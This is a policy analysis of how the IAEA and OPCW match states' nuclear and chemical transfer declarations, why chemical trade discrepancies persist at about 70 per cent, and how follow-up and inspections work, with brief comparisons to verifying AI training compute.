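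The officials also suggested that the IAEA give more detailed feedback, because its lists did not explain clearly enough what was wrong with an entry, and a state could repeat the same mistake in its next report. They also suggested a secure website where states could settle mismatches with each other. Gilligan and colleagues proposed that the IAEA's annual safeguards report give the number of unmatched transfers for each country. Publishing these numbers might do more than another training course, since a government has little reason to correct errors quickly when nobody else can see them.

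A better identifier would help the software pair reports. In *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness*, Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015) propose linking batch names to container identification numbers, which states did not have to report. A cylinder keeps its number even if the two plants give its contents different names. A verification body that wanted to total compute would likewise need every contributing state to use the same identifier for a training run.

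### States that report voluntarily

The five nuclear-weapon states, which the treaty exempts from safeguards, report their exports and imports voluntarily under INFCIRC/207, an IAEA document of 1974. The voluntary reports matter for matching because the five include some of the largest suppliers. The United States alone has exported more than 380,000 tonnes of nuclear material to over 45 countries since the mid-1950s, according to *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* (Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues, 2018).

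INFCIRC/207 leaves each of the five nuclear-weapon states much freedom in how to report. A sender may report a transfer that the receiver leaves out, and entries need not contain every field in Code 10, so analysts have to examine these transfers by hand. After a study in 2013, Gilligan, Oakberg and Whitaker recommended that the five states agree on common reporting practices. The 2016 report went further and suggested revising INFCIRC/207's thresholds.

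Voluntary reporting can still be extensive. *IAEA Reporting*, Hembree's 2016 presentation for American nuclear companies, says the United States requires all its facilities to report imports and exports every month. Hembree lists usual errors such as wrong batch names and weights, cancelled or redirected shipments, and material listed as depleted uranium in one report and enriched uranium in another.

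American policy is to reconcile the companies' data before sending it to the IAEA, which improves accuracy but delays reporting. For annual inventories, companies and the government have the same 30-day deadline, yet reconciling the data after companies submit it takes one to three weeks.

When only one of two states reports a nuclear transfer between them, the IAEA has an unmatched entry to ask about. If a state left out its share of a training run, the other states' declarations would contain no unmatched entry to reveal the omission.

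### A trial with a shared ledger

Frazar and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested whether a shared ledger could improve matching. Several parties can add entries to such a ledger, but nobody can secretly change an old one. The researchers used simulated inventory change reports, initially for transfers between eight material balance areas, and wrote a program that looked for a matching shipment whenever a user entered a receipt.

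The program considered a pair only if the batch name, the chemical element and the codes of the two areas corresponded. It then gave the pair a score:

match score = 1 − mass penalty − time penalty − items penalty

The penalties grew with the differences in weight, date and number of items. Users could set how much each difference counted and how large a difference to ignore; the initial tolerance for dates was 60 days. Pairs with a high enough score counted as matched and the others as partial matches. An analyst could see which penalty had lowered the score, and so tell a cylinder that arrived 90 days after dispatch from one that arrived promptly but 30 kilograms light. The second case might justify a visit to weigh the cylinder.

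Frazar and colleagues concluded that a ledger could try to match reports immediately, produce scores that help inspectors plan their work, and keep a record that would reveal tampering. They acknowledged that ordinary software could do the first two. The trial also had serious limits. Two users could not work on the same ledger from different computers, and every state authority had to be able to read the others' records. The researchers did not think such access feasible in real safeguards.

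Their first step was also too strict for the hardest cases. It would never score a receipt reported under a new batch name, so many of the foreign transfers that the IAEA's software cannot pair would probably fail at this step too.

A shared ledger also cannot correct a false entry. If the enrichment plant puts 1,470 kilograms of uranium into the cylinder but enters 1,500, the factory copies the 1,500, as the rules require, and the two reports match exactly. The ledger keeps the wrong figure and the name of whoever entered it, which is useful once someone weighs the cylinder and finds the shortfall. If both states leave out the transfer, the ledger has no entries to match.

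## Why importers' and exporters' chemical declarations keep disagreeing

The IAEA receives a separate entry for every batch of nuclear material, so its analysts can look for the receipt that matches a shipment. For the chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3, the OPCW receives only one figure a year from country A for its exports to country B, and one from country B for its imports from country A. In about seven cases out of ten, the two figures differ by more than the OPCW's rules allow.

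### One figure per chemical per year

Each state's national authority, the government office responsible for the Convention, adds up the reports of the companies that trade in these chemicals. In the first quarter of the following year, it sends the OPCW its aggregate national data, which give a total for each chemical and break down imports and exports by partner country. If twelve companies in country A make 60 deliveries of triethanolamine, the shampoo ingredient, to nine companies in country B, the OPCW receives only two figures for that trade, A's total exports to B and B's total imports from A.

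A state has to declare its trade in a chemical only above a threshold quantity. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form*, which helps states explain mismatched declarations, lists four of these thresholds.

| Group | Example | Declaration threshold per year |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg |
| Other Schedule 2A chemicals | Amiton, a nerve agent | 100 kg |
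| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, triethanolamine | 30 tonnes |

The thresholds apply to a country's total trade for the year. The Convention sets no minimum weight for a single shipment, so the national total should include even small deliveries by small companies.

The same four quantities also serve as discrepancy thresholds. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes two ways for a transfer discrepancy to arise. Either country A declares exports above the threshold and country B declares no imports, or both declare the trade and their figures differ by more than the threshold. If A declares exports of 500 tonnes of triethanolamine, there is a discrepancy if B declares imports of 465 tonnes, but not if it declares 475.

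This test is cruder than the one for nuclear material because it ignores the size of the trade. A gap of 31 tonnes counts as a discrepancy even if it is only 0.3 per cent of the 10,000 tonnes the two states traded. If one state declares exports of 29 tonnes and the other reports nothing, there is no discrepancy under this test.

Weighing errors can hardly explain the gaps. *MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) puts the declared trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for 2023 at 578,647 tonnes, more than 98 per cent of it in Schedule 3. Spread evenly over the 807 transfers above the threshold that year, this would be about 700 tonnes each. A load-cell scale that meets the IAEA's target value of 0.07 per cent would typically be wrong by half a tonne on that amount. So when two states' declarations differ by more than 30 tonnes, either the paperwork is wrong or some of the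 chemical is missing.

### The record since 2017

The OPCW's annual reports count the discrepancies in each year's trade. A "transfer" in these counts must mean a year's trade in one chemical between two states, since states do not declare individual shipments.

| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | With a discrepancy | Share | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | | | | 66% | |
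| 2018 | | | | 69% | |
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2020 | 1,574 | 823 | 613 | 74% | 94 |
| 2021 | 1,625 | 831 | 618 | 74% | 94 |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

The Stimson Center's *Reconciling Discrepancies in the International Trade of Dual-use Chemicals* (2023), the source of the percentages for 2017 and 2018, called the problem a growing one. The figures supported that description up to 2020, when the OPCW found discrepancies in 613 of 823 transfers. The OPCW's figures then show the share levelling off in 2021 (OPCW, 2023) and falling slightly in 2022. The latest figures, published in November 2025, put it just below its 2019 level (OPCW, 2025).

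Vestergaard and colleagues give a different figure for 2023, 75 per cent, which the OPCW told them in January 2025. The annual report, published ten months later, gives 567 of 807, or about 70 per cent. Corrections may have arrived in between, but neither source explains the change. Figures for 2024 do not seem to be public yet. In April 2026, a year after declarations for 2024 were due, the OPCW was still tracking which states had sent them (*Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026).

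Careless reporting by a handful of governments cannot explain these numbers, because the 2023 discrepancies involved 89 states, compared with 124 that traded in Schedule 3 chemicals. However, a transfer with a 31-tonne gap counts the same as one with a 3,000-tonne gap, and the annual reports don't give the total tonnage of the discrepancies.

The share also seems to describe states' declarations before anyone had reconciled them. If so, it would stay at 70 per cent even if governments later explained every mismatch. Vestergaard and colleagues find that many are never explained.

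### Mistakes in the figures

The simplest cause is a data-entry error, which the OPCW lists among the most frequent causes. Some companies report litres instead of kilograms, or kilograms instead of tonnes. Commas also cause errors, because "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. Misreading the comma can create a gap of 1,498.5 tonnes.

A company may also name the wrong chemical. In the OPCW's example, country A declares exports to country B of 55 tonnes of the Schedule 3 chemical methyldiethanolamine and "less than 30 tonnes" of triethanolamine. Country B declares imports of 20 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine and 32 tonnes of triethanolamine. The OPCW reports a discrepancy of 35 tonnes in methyldiethanolamine. Country A checks its records and finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were triethanolamine.

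| Tonnes | A's first declaration | A's actual exports | B's declaration | Gap after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyldiethanolamine | 55 | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Triethanolamine | less than 30 (in fact 11) | 31 | 32 | 1 |

Both gaps are now under 30 tonnes, so they no longer count as a discrepancy. But 15 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine that left A still do not appear in B's imports, and nobody has to account for them.

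Sometimes the two states describe the same goods correctly but at different levels of detail. One commercial flame retardant is a mixture of two Schedule 2 chemicals, and the mixture and each ingredient have their own registry numbers. Country A declares 58 tonnes of the mixture. Country B declares 22.6 tonnes of one ingredient and 35.4 tonnes of the other. Comparing the declarations by registry number produces three discrepancies, of 58, 35.4 and 22.6 tonnes, even though the two countries' totals match.

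### Correct declarations that disagree

Mixtures cause discrepancies even when both states identify the chemical correctly. Under the OPCW's rules, a state need not declare a mixture containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical. For Schedule 2A the limit is 1 per cent, with a partial exemption up to 10 per cent for small quantities. When a state does declare a mixture, it should count only the weight of the scheduled chemical. Several national authorities told Vestergaard and colleagues that companies often fail to recognise that a mixture contains a scheduled chemical.

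States may set a stricter limit than 30 per cent in their own law. In another of the OPCW's examples, country A counts mixtures above 10 per cent and country B counts them only above 30 per cent. A declares exports to B of 25.8 tonnes of methylphosphonic dichloride, a nerve-agent precursor, and B declares imports of 21 tonnes. The missing 4.8 tonnes are in mixtures that A counts and B does not. The OPCW records a discrepancy because the difference exceeds the one-tonne threshold for this chemical. Neither state has made a mistake, so neither has to change its declaration. If the trade continues, their declarations will differ again next year.

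Applying a threshold at the wrong level has much the same effect. Suppose both countries require a company to report only if it trades at least a tonne of a Schedule 2B chemical. Country A's exporters sell 2.6 tonnes to country B, but only one of them, which sold 1.2 tonnes, reaches the threshold, so A declares 1.2 tonnes. If each buyer in B buys at least a tonne, B declares all 2.6 tonnes. The declarations then differ by 1.4 tonnes even though the two countries have identical laws. Unlike in the mixtures example, the rule itself is wrong here, because the threshold should apply to the national total.

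Other pairs of figures differ because a shipment left in one year and arrived in the next. A single delivery of 40 tonnes can then cause a discrepancy in both years. The OPCW deducts the quantity from both years once a state points this out. When trade is steady throughout the year, the discrepancies partly cancel out, because last December's late shipments make up for this December's. The problem is worst for chemicals shipped in a few large consignments.

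### Disagreement over the route

For a declaration, the exporter is the country the chemical physically left and the importer is the country where it ends up, but companies often go by the paperwork instead. Suppose a trader in country C buys a chemical from country A and sells it to a factory in country B, and the goods travel directly from A to B. If A's exporter reports the country on the invoice, A declares an export to C, which received nothing, and B declares an import from A. The OPCW then has two mismatches from one shipment and three countries to question instead of two.

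Vestergaard and colleagues name such back-to-back sales as a significant cause. Shipping through a third country can have the same result if the exporter declares that country as the destination. Goods may also enter and leave a free port or free trade zone without the national authority knowing. Within a customs union, a company that sends a chemical from, say, Spain to Germany completes no customs formalities and may not realise that this is still an export under the Convention.

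Some national authorities base their declarations on export permits instead of company reports. If a company obtains a permit and then cancels the sale, the authority may declare an export that never took place.

Finally, if a state sends no declaration, all the above-threshold trade its partners declare with it becomes a discrepancy. In 2024, 102 states submitted annual declarations on their past activities, 76 of them on time. Lateness does not explain the overall discrepancy rate, though. For 2018, 84 of 93 declarations arrived on time, a record according to the OPCW (2023), yet discrepancies still affected 69 per cent of transfers. About three quarters of declarations were on time for both 2020 and 2023, but the discrepancy rate was four percentage points lower for 2023.

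### What "less than 30 tonnes" conceals

A state may replace a small figure in its breakdown by country with "<30 tonnes", or the equivalent for another threshold. In the triethanolamine example, A declared "<30" and B declared 32 tonnes. The difference could have been anything from just over 2 tonnes to 32, so the OPCW could not tell whether it exceeded 30. The OPCW marks such a comparison "not applicable" and does not report it to the states.

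If one state writes "<30" and the other declares X tonnes, the gap is between X − 30 and X tonnes. When X is 60 or more, the gap must be at least 30 tonnes. When X is between 30 and 60, there may or may not be a discrepancy.

This could easily have hidden the 35-tonne discrepancy in methyldiethanolamine. Country B declared its import as 20 tonnes, but the rules would have let it write "<30" there as well. The gap from Country A's 55 tonnes would then have been anywhere between 25 and 55 tonnes. Country A would have had no clear reason to check its records, and might never have found that it had named the wrong chemical.

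The trading partner's figure at least helps limit what the entry conceals, but a body adding up states' compute shares would have no such figure.

### The attempted cures

The OPCW's member states have tried to fix the definitions since at least 2000, when they agreed on the 30 per cent limit for mixtures. Under a 2002 decision on compiling aggregate national data, each state is to add up the trade of all its companies before applying the threshold, and may use the "<30 tonnes" entry. A 2008 decision defined import and export by the physical movement of the goods, and a 2009 decision added the limits for mixtures with Schedule 2A chemicals.

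These rules are sensible, but an international decision changes little until governments write it into the laws that their companies follow. The per-company threshold contradicts the 2002 decision and invoice-based reporting contradicts the 2008 decision, yet both still cause discrepancies. The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) asked governments whether they had implemented the 2008 decision and, nine years after that decision was adopted, still offered "Later" and "Not known" as answers to when they would.

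The OPCW sent out the survey after reviewing states' explanations for their 2015 discrepancies. The most common causes were differences in how states implemented the decisions and collected their data. The survey therefore asked where each authority got its figures, which thresholds it applied, and whether it told the OPCW about shipments that left in one year and arrived in the next.

The Stimson Center later answered part of this by studying the laws of more than 30 countries with substantial trade in these chemicals. Most of them require companies to report only trade above the Convention's thresholds. Stimson treats this as normal and attributes mismatches to the countries with lower thresholds. Germany, for example, makes companies report Schedule 3 trade above one tonne, and Canada makes them report all of it. But the OPCW's example with 1.2 and 2.6 tonnes suggests that the majority's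 higher thresholds are the problem. If a company can trade 29 tonnes without reporting it, its government cannot include those tonnes in the national total. Canada's total should be closer to the truth, and will differ from most of its partners' totals for that reason.

The new customs codes of 2017 addressed misidentification. Customs officers worldwide classify goods by six-digit codes, and many scheduled chemicals used to share codes. Phosgene, thionyl chloride and five other Schedule 3 chemicals all came under 2812.10. These seven have had separate codes since January 2017, when a revision covered the 33 most traded scheduled chemicals. Two chemicals on that list, methyldiethanolamine and the closely related ethyldiethanolamine, still share 2922.17. The revision made little difference for less common chemicals. Methylphosphonic dichloride, from the mixtures example, shares a code with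 at least five other scheduled chemicals.

Discrepancies became more frequent in the three years after the codes were introduced. The codes may still have worked, because countries adopted them at different times, and a state that starts to notice trade it used to miss will disagree with partners that still miss it. But a code can only help an authority that sees the customs data, and some officials told Vestergaard and colleagues that customs was a "black box" to them. Where the customs service is itself the national authority, it can check companies' reports directly against import and export papers.

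Vestergaard and colleagues also tested a shared ledger, as Frazar's team did for nuclear material. The buying and selling companies both enter each sale in the ledger, which flags any difference before their governments compile totals. It can also convert units and allow for concentration. Twelve national authorities tried it, along with industry bodies and the OPCW, and users logged 362 hours. The trial used fictional states and companies, so it could not measure how many real discrepancies the ledger would prevent. Some governments would have to change their laws to use it, and the software would have to include every country's reporting rules.

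One critic objected that the project amounted to "balancing the books for the sake of balancing the books". Vestergaard and colleagues accept that smugglers would not declare their shipments, but reply that as long as honest traders' declarations disagree so often, nobody can tell which mismatches deserve attention. The figures support this. The OPCW finds about 700 discrepancies per 1,000 chemical transfers above the threshold, and a diversion among them would look like the rest. By comparison, a limit of two standard errors produces about 45 false alarms per 1,000 nuclear batches.

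The most recent efforts have gone into training. The OPCW held workshops on discrepancies in Seoul and Madrid in 2024, and officials from 128 member states discussed good practice at a meeting (OPCW, 2025). Any benefit would come too late to show in the 2023 figures.

### Why the rate has hardly moved

A discrepancy can come from either state's declaration, so a government cannot eliminate discrepancies by correcting only its own figures. Suppose every state reports a given transfer correctly 55 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of its partner's. Both figures will then be right in 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30 per cent, of cases, which is roughly the proportion that agrees today. A government that eliminated all its own errors would still find discrepancies in 45 per cent of its transfers. This is only an illustration, as the real error rates are unknown, but it shows why a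 government might pay for a better system and see disappointing results.

The yearly totals also make errors hard to trace. When the OPCW writes to the two states in the summer, it can tell them that their figures for triethanolamine differ by 35 tonnes, but not which of the 60 deliveries to check. Each authority must then ask its companies, often more than a year after the delivery, and some lack the legal power to make companies help. Many must then contact the other government through embassies and foreign ministries. According to Vestergaard and colleagues, this can take from several months to more than a year, and sometimes the other government never answers. Errors in training compute would be just as hard to trace if states declared one national total a year, because nobody could tell which training run a gap came from.

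Correcting a declaration does not remove the cause of the disagreement. A state can quickly amend last year's figure, but if its law exempts small exporters from reporting, it will make the same error this year. Vestergaard and colleagues point out that the Convention does not explicitly require states to reconcile their figures. A government also gains little from changing its law, particularly if its trading partners keep theirs.

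### Schedule 1 transfers

Declarations agree much more often for Schedule 1 chemicals, which have few or no peaceful uses. States notify the OPCW of each transfer in advance and list it again in their annual declarations. Of the 29 transfers declared for 2023, both states had notified and declared 28. Only the receiving state reported the other one.

| Year of trade | Transfers | Notified by both states | Notified and declared by both |
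|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19 | 19 | 15 |
| 2021 | 23 | 22 | 19 |
| 2022 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 2023 | 29 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 81 | 78 | 71 |

The 2023 agreement rate covers only 29 transfers, so one more omission would have lowered it from 97 to 93 per cent. If these transfers were a random sample, the underlying rate could plausibly be as low as 82 per cent. That is still far above the 30 per cent rate for Schedule 2 and 3 transfers, so chance cannot explain the difference.

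It is much harder to say how much of the contrast is due to notifying each transfer. Only 17 states declared any Schedule 1 transfers for 2023. The quantities are small, mostly for research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and governments control these substances so strictly that they can hardly overlook a shipment. The Schedule 1 figures also show only whether both states reported a transfer, while a Schedule 2 or 3 transfer counts as matched only if the quantities roughly agree. A transfer that neither state declared would not be among the 81.

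A comparison within Schedule 1 avoids some of these problems because the chemicals, states and controls are the same. In seven cases, all in 2020 and 2021, both governments had notified a transfer but only one included it in its annual declaration. Seven cases are few, and the pandemic was disrupting declarations in those years, but the cases suggest that governments report a transfer more reliably while arranging it than in a declaration the following spring.

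The OPCW could probably handle the number of reports if states also notified it of every Schedule 2 and 3 shipment. At 20 tonnes a load, the trade declared for 2023 would fill about 29,000 loads, whereas the IAEA was handling half a million nuclear transfers a year a decade ago. Governments are more worried about confidentiality. Some told Vestergaard and colleagues that they feared "verification creep", in which the OPCW would see individual companies' sales, something the Convention never allowed it to do. Reporting each shipment would not be enough by itself either, because the IAEA gets such reports for nuclear material and still has trouble matching foreign transfers.

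## What follows a mismatch: queries, amendments and inspections

The OPCW deals with discrepancies in chemical trade by writing to each state involved once a year, listing the state's discrepancies with its trading partners and asking it to explain them.

The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a non-binding guide for national authorities, shows what such a letter contains. With the handbook's fictional country codes replaced, country B might receive this:

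| Exporter | Tonnes exported | Chemical | Importer | Tonnes imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Triethanolamine | B | 100 |
| C | 40 | Triethanolamine | B | |

The blank means that B declared no import from C. Each state sees only the discrepancies that involve it, so country A's letter contains only the first row and country C's only the second.

This protects other states' trade figures, but it makes some errors harder to find. Suppose 60 tonnes travel from A to C through a free port in B. A declares an export to B, C declares an import from B, and B declares nothing. A and C each see one unexplained gap. Only B sees both, and its authority doesn't know about the delivery. The OPCW has every state's declarations, but states are the ones asked in the handbook to look for gaps of similar size that may come from the same shipment.

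The handbook suggests eight steps. A state should first check that the letter reproduces its declaration correctly, since an earlier amendment may never have reached the OPCW. It should then compare the discrepancies with each other and with those in previous years' letters, recheck its arithmetic, and consult customs or licensing data. If the cause is still unclear, it should go back to the companies, including any that used to trade in the chemical but reported nothing this time.

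The sixth step is to approach the other state. Some governments may not share trade data with foreign authorities, but they can still give hints, such as the port of entry or the approximate date of arrival. Others ask their exporter to have the customer contact its own national authority. If this fails too, the state may look for traders it does not know about, for example through chambers of commerce. The last step is to report the result to the OPCW, even if the state has found nothing.

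None of these steps has a deadline. In 2004 the OPCW's Executive Council, the 41 member states that oversee its work, urged governments to respond within 90 days to queries about their declarations. The handbook applies this period only to queries that do not involve another state, and explicitly excludes transfer discrepancies. When an error leaves it unclear whether inspectors may visit a plant, the OPCW sends a reminder after 60 days and informs the Executive Council after 90. It has no such procedure for discrepancy letters.

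### Which answers change a declaration

States can reply on a spreadsheet and choose the cause of each discrepancy from a list. The OPCW's guidance on the form explains which answers change the declared figure.

| Answer | Effect on the state's declaration |
|---|---|
| Drafting error, wrong chemical or wrong quantity | The OPCW enters the new figure as an amendment |
| No declaration | The state must still send the missing declaration |
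| Shipment over the year end | None; the OPCW adjusts the discrepancy instead |
| Stricter national limit for mixtures | None |
| National weight threshold for each company | None |
| Not identified | None; the state confirms its figure |
| Other | Depends on the explanation |

A state that chooses an answer in the first row agrees that the form itself serves as an amendment. Otherwise, the state has to send a replacement page for the declaration, preferably with the changed figures underlined. In the example of the misnamed chemical, country A would enter 20 tonnes as the quantity affected and 35 tonnes as its new export figure for methyldiethanolamine. It would also have to send a separate amendment for triethanolamine, which was not in its discrepancy letter.

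The OPCW's guidance requires no amendment when a mismatch results from a company threshold, and it is hard to see why. In its example, country A declared only 1.2 of the 2.6 tonnes that its companies sold. That declaration contradicts a 2002 decision that the guidance cites, yet the guidance lets A explain the error without correcting it.

"Not identified" means that the state has checked its data and found neither an error nor anything else that would help resolve the mismatch. The OPCW treats this as confirmation of the original figure. If country A has declared exports of 500 tonnes and country B imports of 465, and both answer "not identified", the OPCW has two confirmed figures and an unresolved gap of 35 tonnes. The guidance has no rule for choosing between them. Inspectors can't settle the matter by weighing the chemical either, because by then a factory has probably used it to make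 a product such as shampoo.

The answer is also the same whether the state searched for ten minutes or a month. Telling the OPCW what steps the state took would help to distinguish the two, but the handbook only recommends this.

### Keeping the other state's name out of email

A state's reply about a discrepancy can reveal another state's confidential information. Each state decides how confidential its own declarations are, so one state may consider its exports harmless while the importing state treats the same trade as highly protected. The OPCW classifies each discrepancy letter at the highest level that applies to the information in it. But it reports that states have sometimes replied by ordinary email or post, disclosing information the other state had classified, which may breach the Convention's confidentiality rules.

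The OPCW therefore gives every discrepancy a unique key code. A state can email the completed form, and if it needs to explain an unusual cause in the message, it cites the code instead of naming the other state. An outsider who intercepts the message learns that somebody has explained a particular discrepancy, but not who traded with whom. States can send confidential details through a secure electronic system, in which the OPCW receives each message and forwards it to the other state. By the end of 2024, this system had 126 active users from 66 of the 193 member states (OPCW).

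The OPCW would like states to classify less, and points out that annual national totals do not necessarily reveal any company's business. That holds when a dozen companies trade in a chemical, but when only one does, the national total is that company's figure. National totals of training compute would often have the same problem, since few countries have more than a handful of companies that could train a very large model.

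### The delay

The OPCW's figures for 2023 show how slow this process is. States had until 30 March 2024 to declare that year's trade, and the discrepancy letters went out that summer. The count of 567 discrepancies appears in a report dated 27 November 2025, almost 23 months after the end of 2023 and almost 20 months after the declarations were due.

States receive their first letters well before the public sees any figures, but some cases have to wait for a second letter. If a chemical left country A in December 2023 and reached country B in January 2024, the matching gap appears only in the letters about 2024 trade, in the summer of 2025. The OPCW's report does not give how many discrepancies states had explained by the time it was published, so outsiders cannot work out how long a typical case stays open.

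A body that verified training compute at this pace would be asking about a model its developer had released long ago and perhaps already replaced.

### Routine inspections

A trade discrepancy cannot by itself cause an OPCW inspection. Routine inspections are visits to declared plant sites, and the rules for choosing them do not mention trade discrepancies. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the OPCW assesses the risk that each site poses and visits the riskier ones more often. It selects Schedule 3 sites and plants that make unlisted organic chemicals largely at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about the site. A discrepancy would be of little use in choosing sites, because it applies to a whole country and does not identify a plant.

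The Convention also limits how many of these randomly selected inspections a state can receive in a year. The limit is three plus 5 per cent of the state's declared sites of these two types, or 20 if that is lower. A state with 100 such sites would receive at most eight, however many discrepancies it had.

Inspectors might not even be able to visit the importer under these rules. A site must declare Schedule 2 chemicals if it produces, processes or consumes enough of them, but Schedule 3 chemicals only if it produces them. Buying and using 500 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, therefore doesn't require a factory to declare itself. Since nearly all the declared trade is in Schedule 3 chemicals, much of what is traded may end up in places that routine inspectors have no reason to visit.

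The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, compared with 241 per year before the pandemic. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to visit every site once at the 2024 rate.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Years to visit all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |

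In the 200 inspections, inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", which are questions that they cannot settle on site and that the OPCW's Director-General must take up with the state. Eleven inspections left issues that needed further attention, and after 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Another three took place at plants that were not subject to inspection, because of errors in the plants' declarations.

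These results suggest that declared plants are mostly used as their owners say, but that the paperwork is often incomplete. "No uncertainties in 200 inspections" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because inspectors took and analysed samples in only six of them. The inspections were also not designed to explain the 567 trade discrepancies, so their results shed little light on those.

### Clarification and challenge inspection

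Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives states stronger ways to pursue doubts about each other's compliance. One state can ask another to clarify anything that raises such a doubt, and the other must answer within ten days. It can also send the request through the Executive Council, which forwards it within 24 hours and again allows ten days for a reply. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the requesting state can ask for a special session of all the member states.

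A government could raise a trade discrepancy under Article IX, which would set a deadline. But this would also turn what may be a clerical error into a formal question about compliance, and few governments would want to do that to a trading partner.

Challenge inspection goes further, because any member state can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another member's territory, declared or not, to resolve a question of possible non-compliance. The inspected state cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three quarters of its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The state may receive as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It must give them access within 108 hours of their arrival, although it can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms they see.

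No state is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW received no request in 2024 but trained for one during the year, because it has to be ready at any time. States have probably held back partly because a request amounts to a public accusation. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused may demand an inspection in return. Governments may also prefer not to reveal evidence from their intelligence services.

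The OPCW cannot begin a challenge inspection unless a member state requests one, however many discrepancies it has on file. The state could cite a transfer discrepancy as part of its evidence, but a gap of 35 tonnes between two yearly totals would be weak evidence by itself.

### What the IAEA can demand

The IAEA can start more of the follow-up itself. Under its 1972 template for safeguards agreements, a state must expand on or clarify any report when the agency asks, as far as this is relevant to safeguards. The state must also send a special report without delay if it believes it may have lost more nuclear material than an agreed limit, or if seals or barriers have changed so that someone could have removed material. A significant delay during an international transfer can also require a special report. If the uranium cylinder from country A were weeks overdue in country B, the state responsible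 for it might have to report this long before its next routine report.

The next measure is a special inspection, which gives inspectors more visits than the routine number, or access to information and places that routine inspectors are not allowed to see. The IAEA may seek one to verify a special report, or if the state's information and explanations, together with the results of routine inspections, are not adequate for the agency to do its job. An unmatched shipment could therefore lead to a special inspection if the state could not explain it, although no such case is publicly known.

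A special inspection begins with consultations and normally needs the state's agreement. If the state and the IAEA disagree about access, they can go to arbitration. But the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, can decide that access is essential and urgent. The state must then grant it immediately, even if arbitration is under way. If the state still refuses, inspectors cannot force their way in, but the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

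In 1992, the IAEA carried out a special inspection in Romania, at the new government's request, to investigate a secret plutonium experiment from the Ceaușescu years. The following year, North Korea refused the IAEA's request for a special inspection.

### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. The next month, the government gave the IAEA its initial report on all its nuclear material. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. That is about 1% of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity.

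Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon, including traces wiped from equipment. Laboratories could test the story because plutonium contains a kind of clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the clock starts again each time a plant separates plutonium from used fuel. After t years, the ratio between the two is approximately:

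americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. Plutonium from a single operation in 1990 should have given a single date, but the samples indicated several operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium that North Korea presented also differed in isotopic composition from the plutonium in the waste, though both were supposed to come from the same operation.

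The analysis showed that the declaration was incomplete, but not whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Waste from reprocessing could help to determine the amount. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites near Yongbyon that appeared to store such waste. North Korea said they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme.

In February 1993, nine months after the initial report, IAEA Director General Hans Blix requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused. The Board called on it to grant access, and on 12 March the government announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider and honour its safeguards agreement. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day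 before it was to take effect, but did not open the sites.

A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant, and postponed the question of past plutonium production until construction of two new power reactors was well advanced. Construction never got that far. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the IAEA has never carried out the special inspection.

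The safeguards system quickly detected North Korea's false declaration but could not make the state correct it. Inspectors could take plutonium samples and laboratories could date them, which exposed the mismatch. Transit matching played no role, because no second state had reported a shipment or receipt that contradicted North Korea's figures.

### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. The OPCW verified their destruction but soon doubted that the declaration was complete. In 2014 it set up a team to question the government about the gaps.

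Over the next decade, Syria submitted 20 amendments. According to the OPCW, these added a production facility, four research and development facilities, activities with six undeclared warfare agents and a substantial number of munitions. The queries therefore led to some disclosures. But of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised since 2014, only seven had been resolved by the end of 2024. The other 19 potentially involved large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

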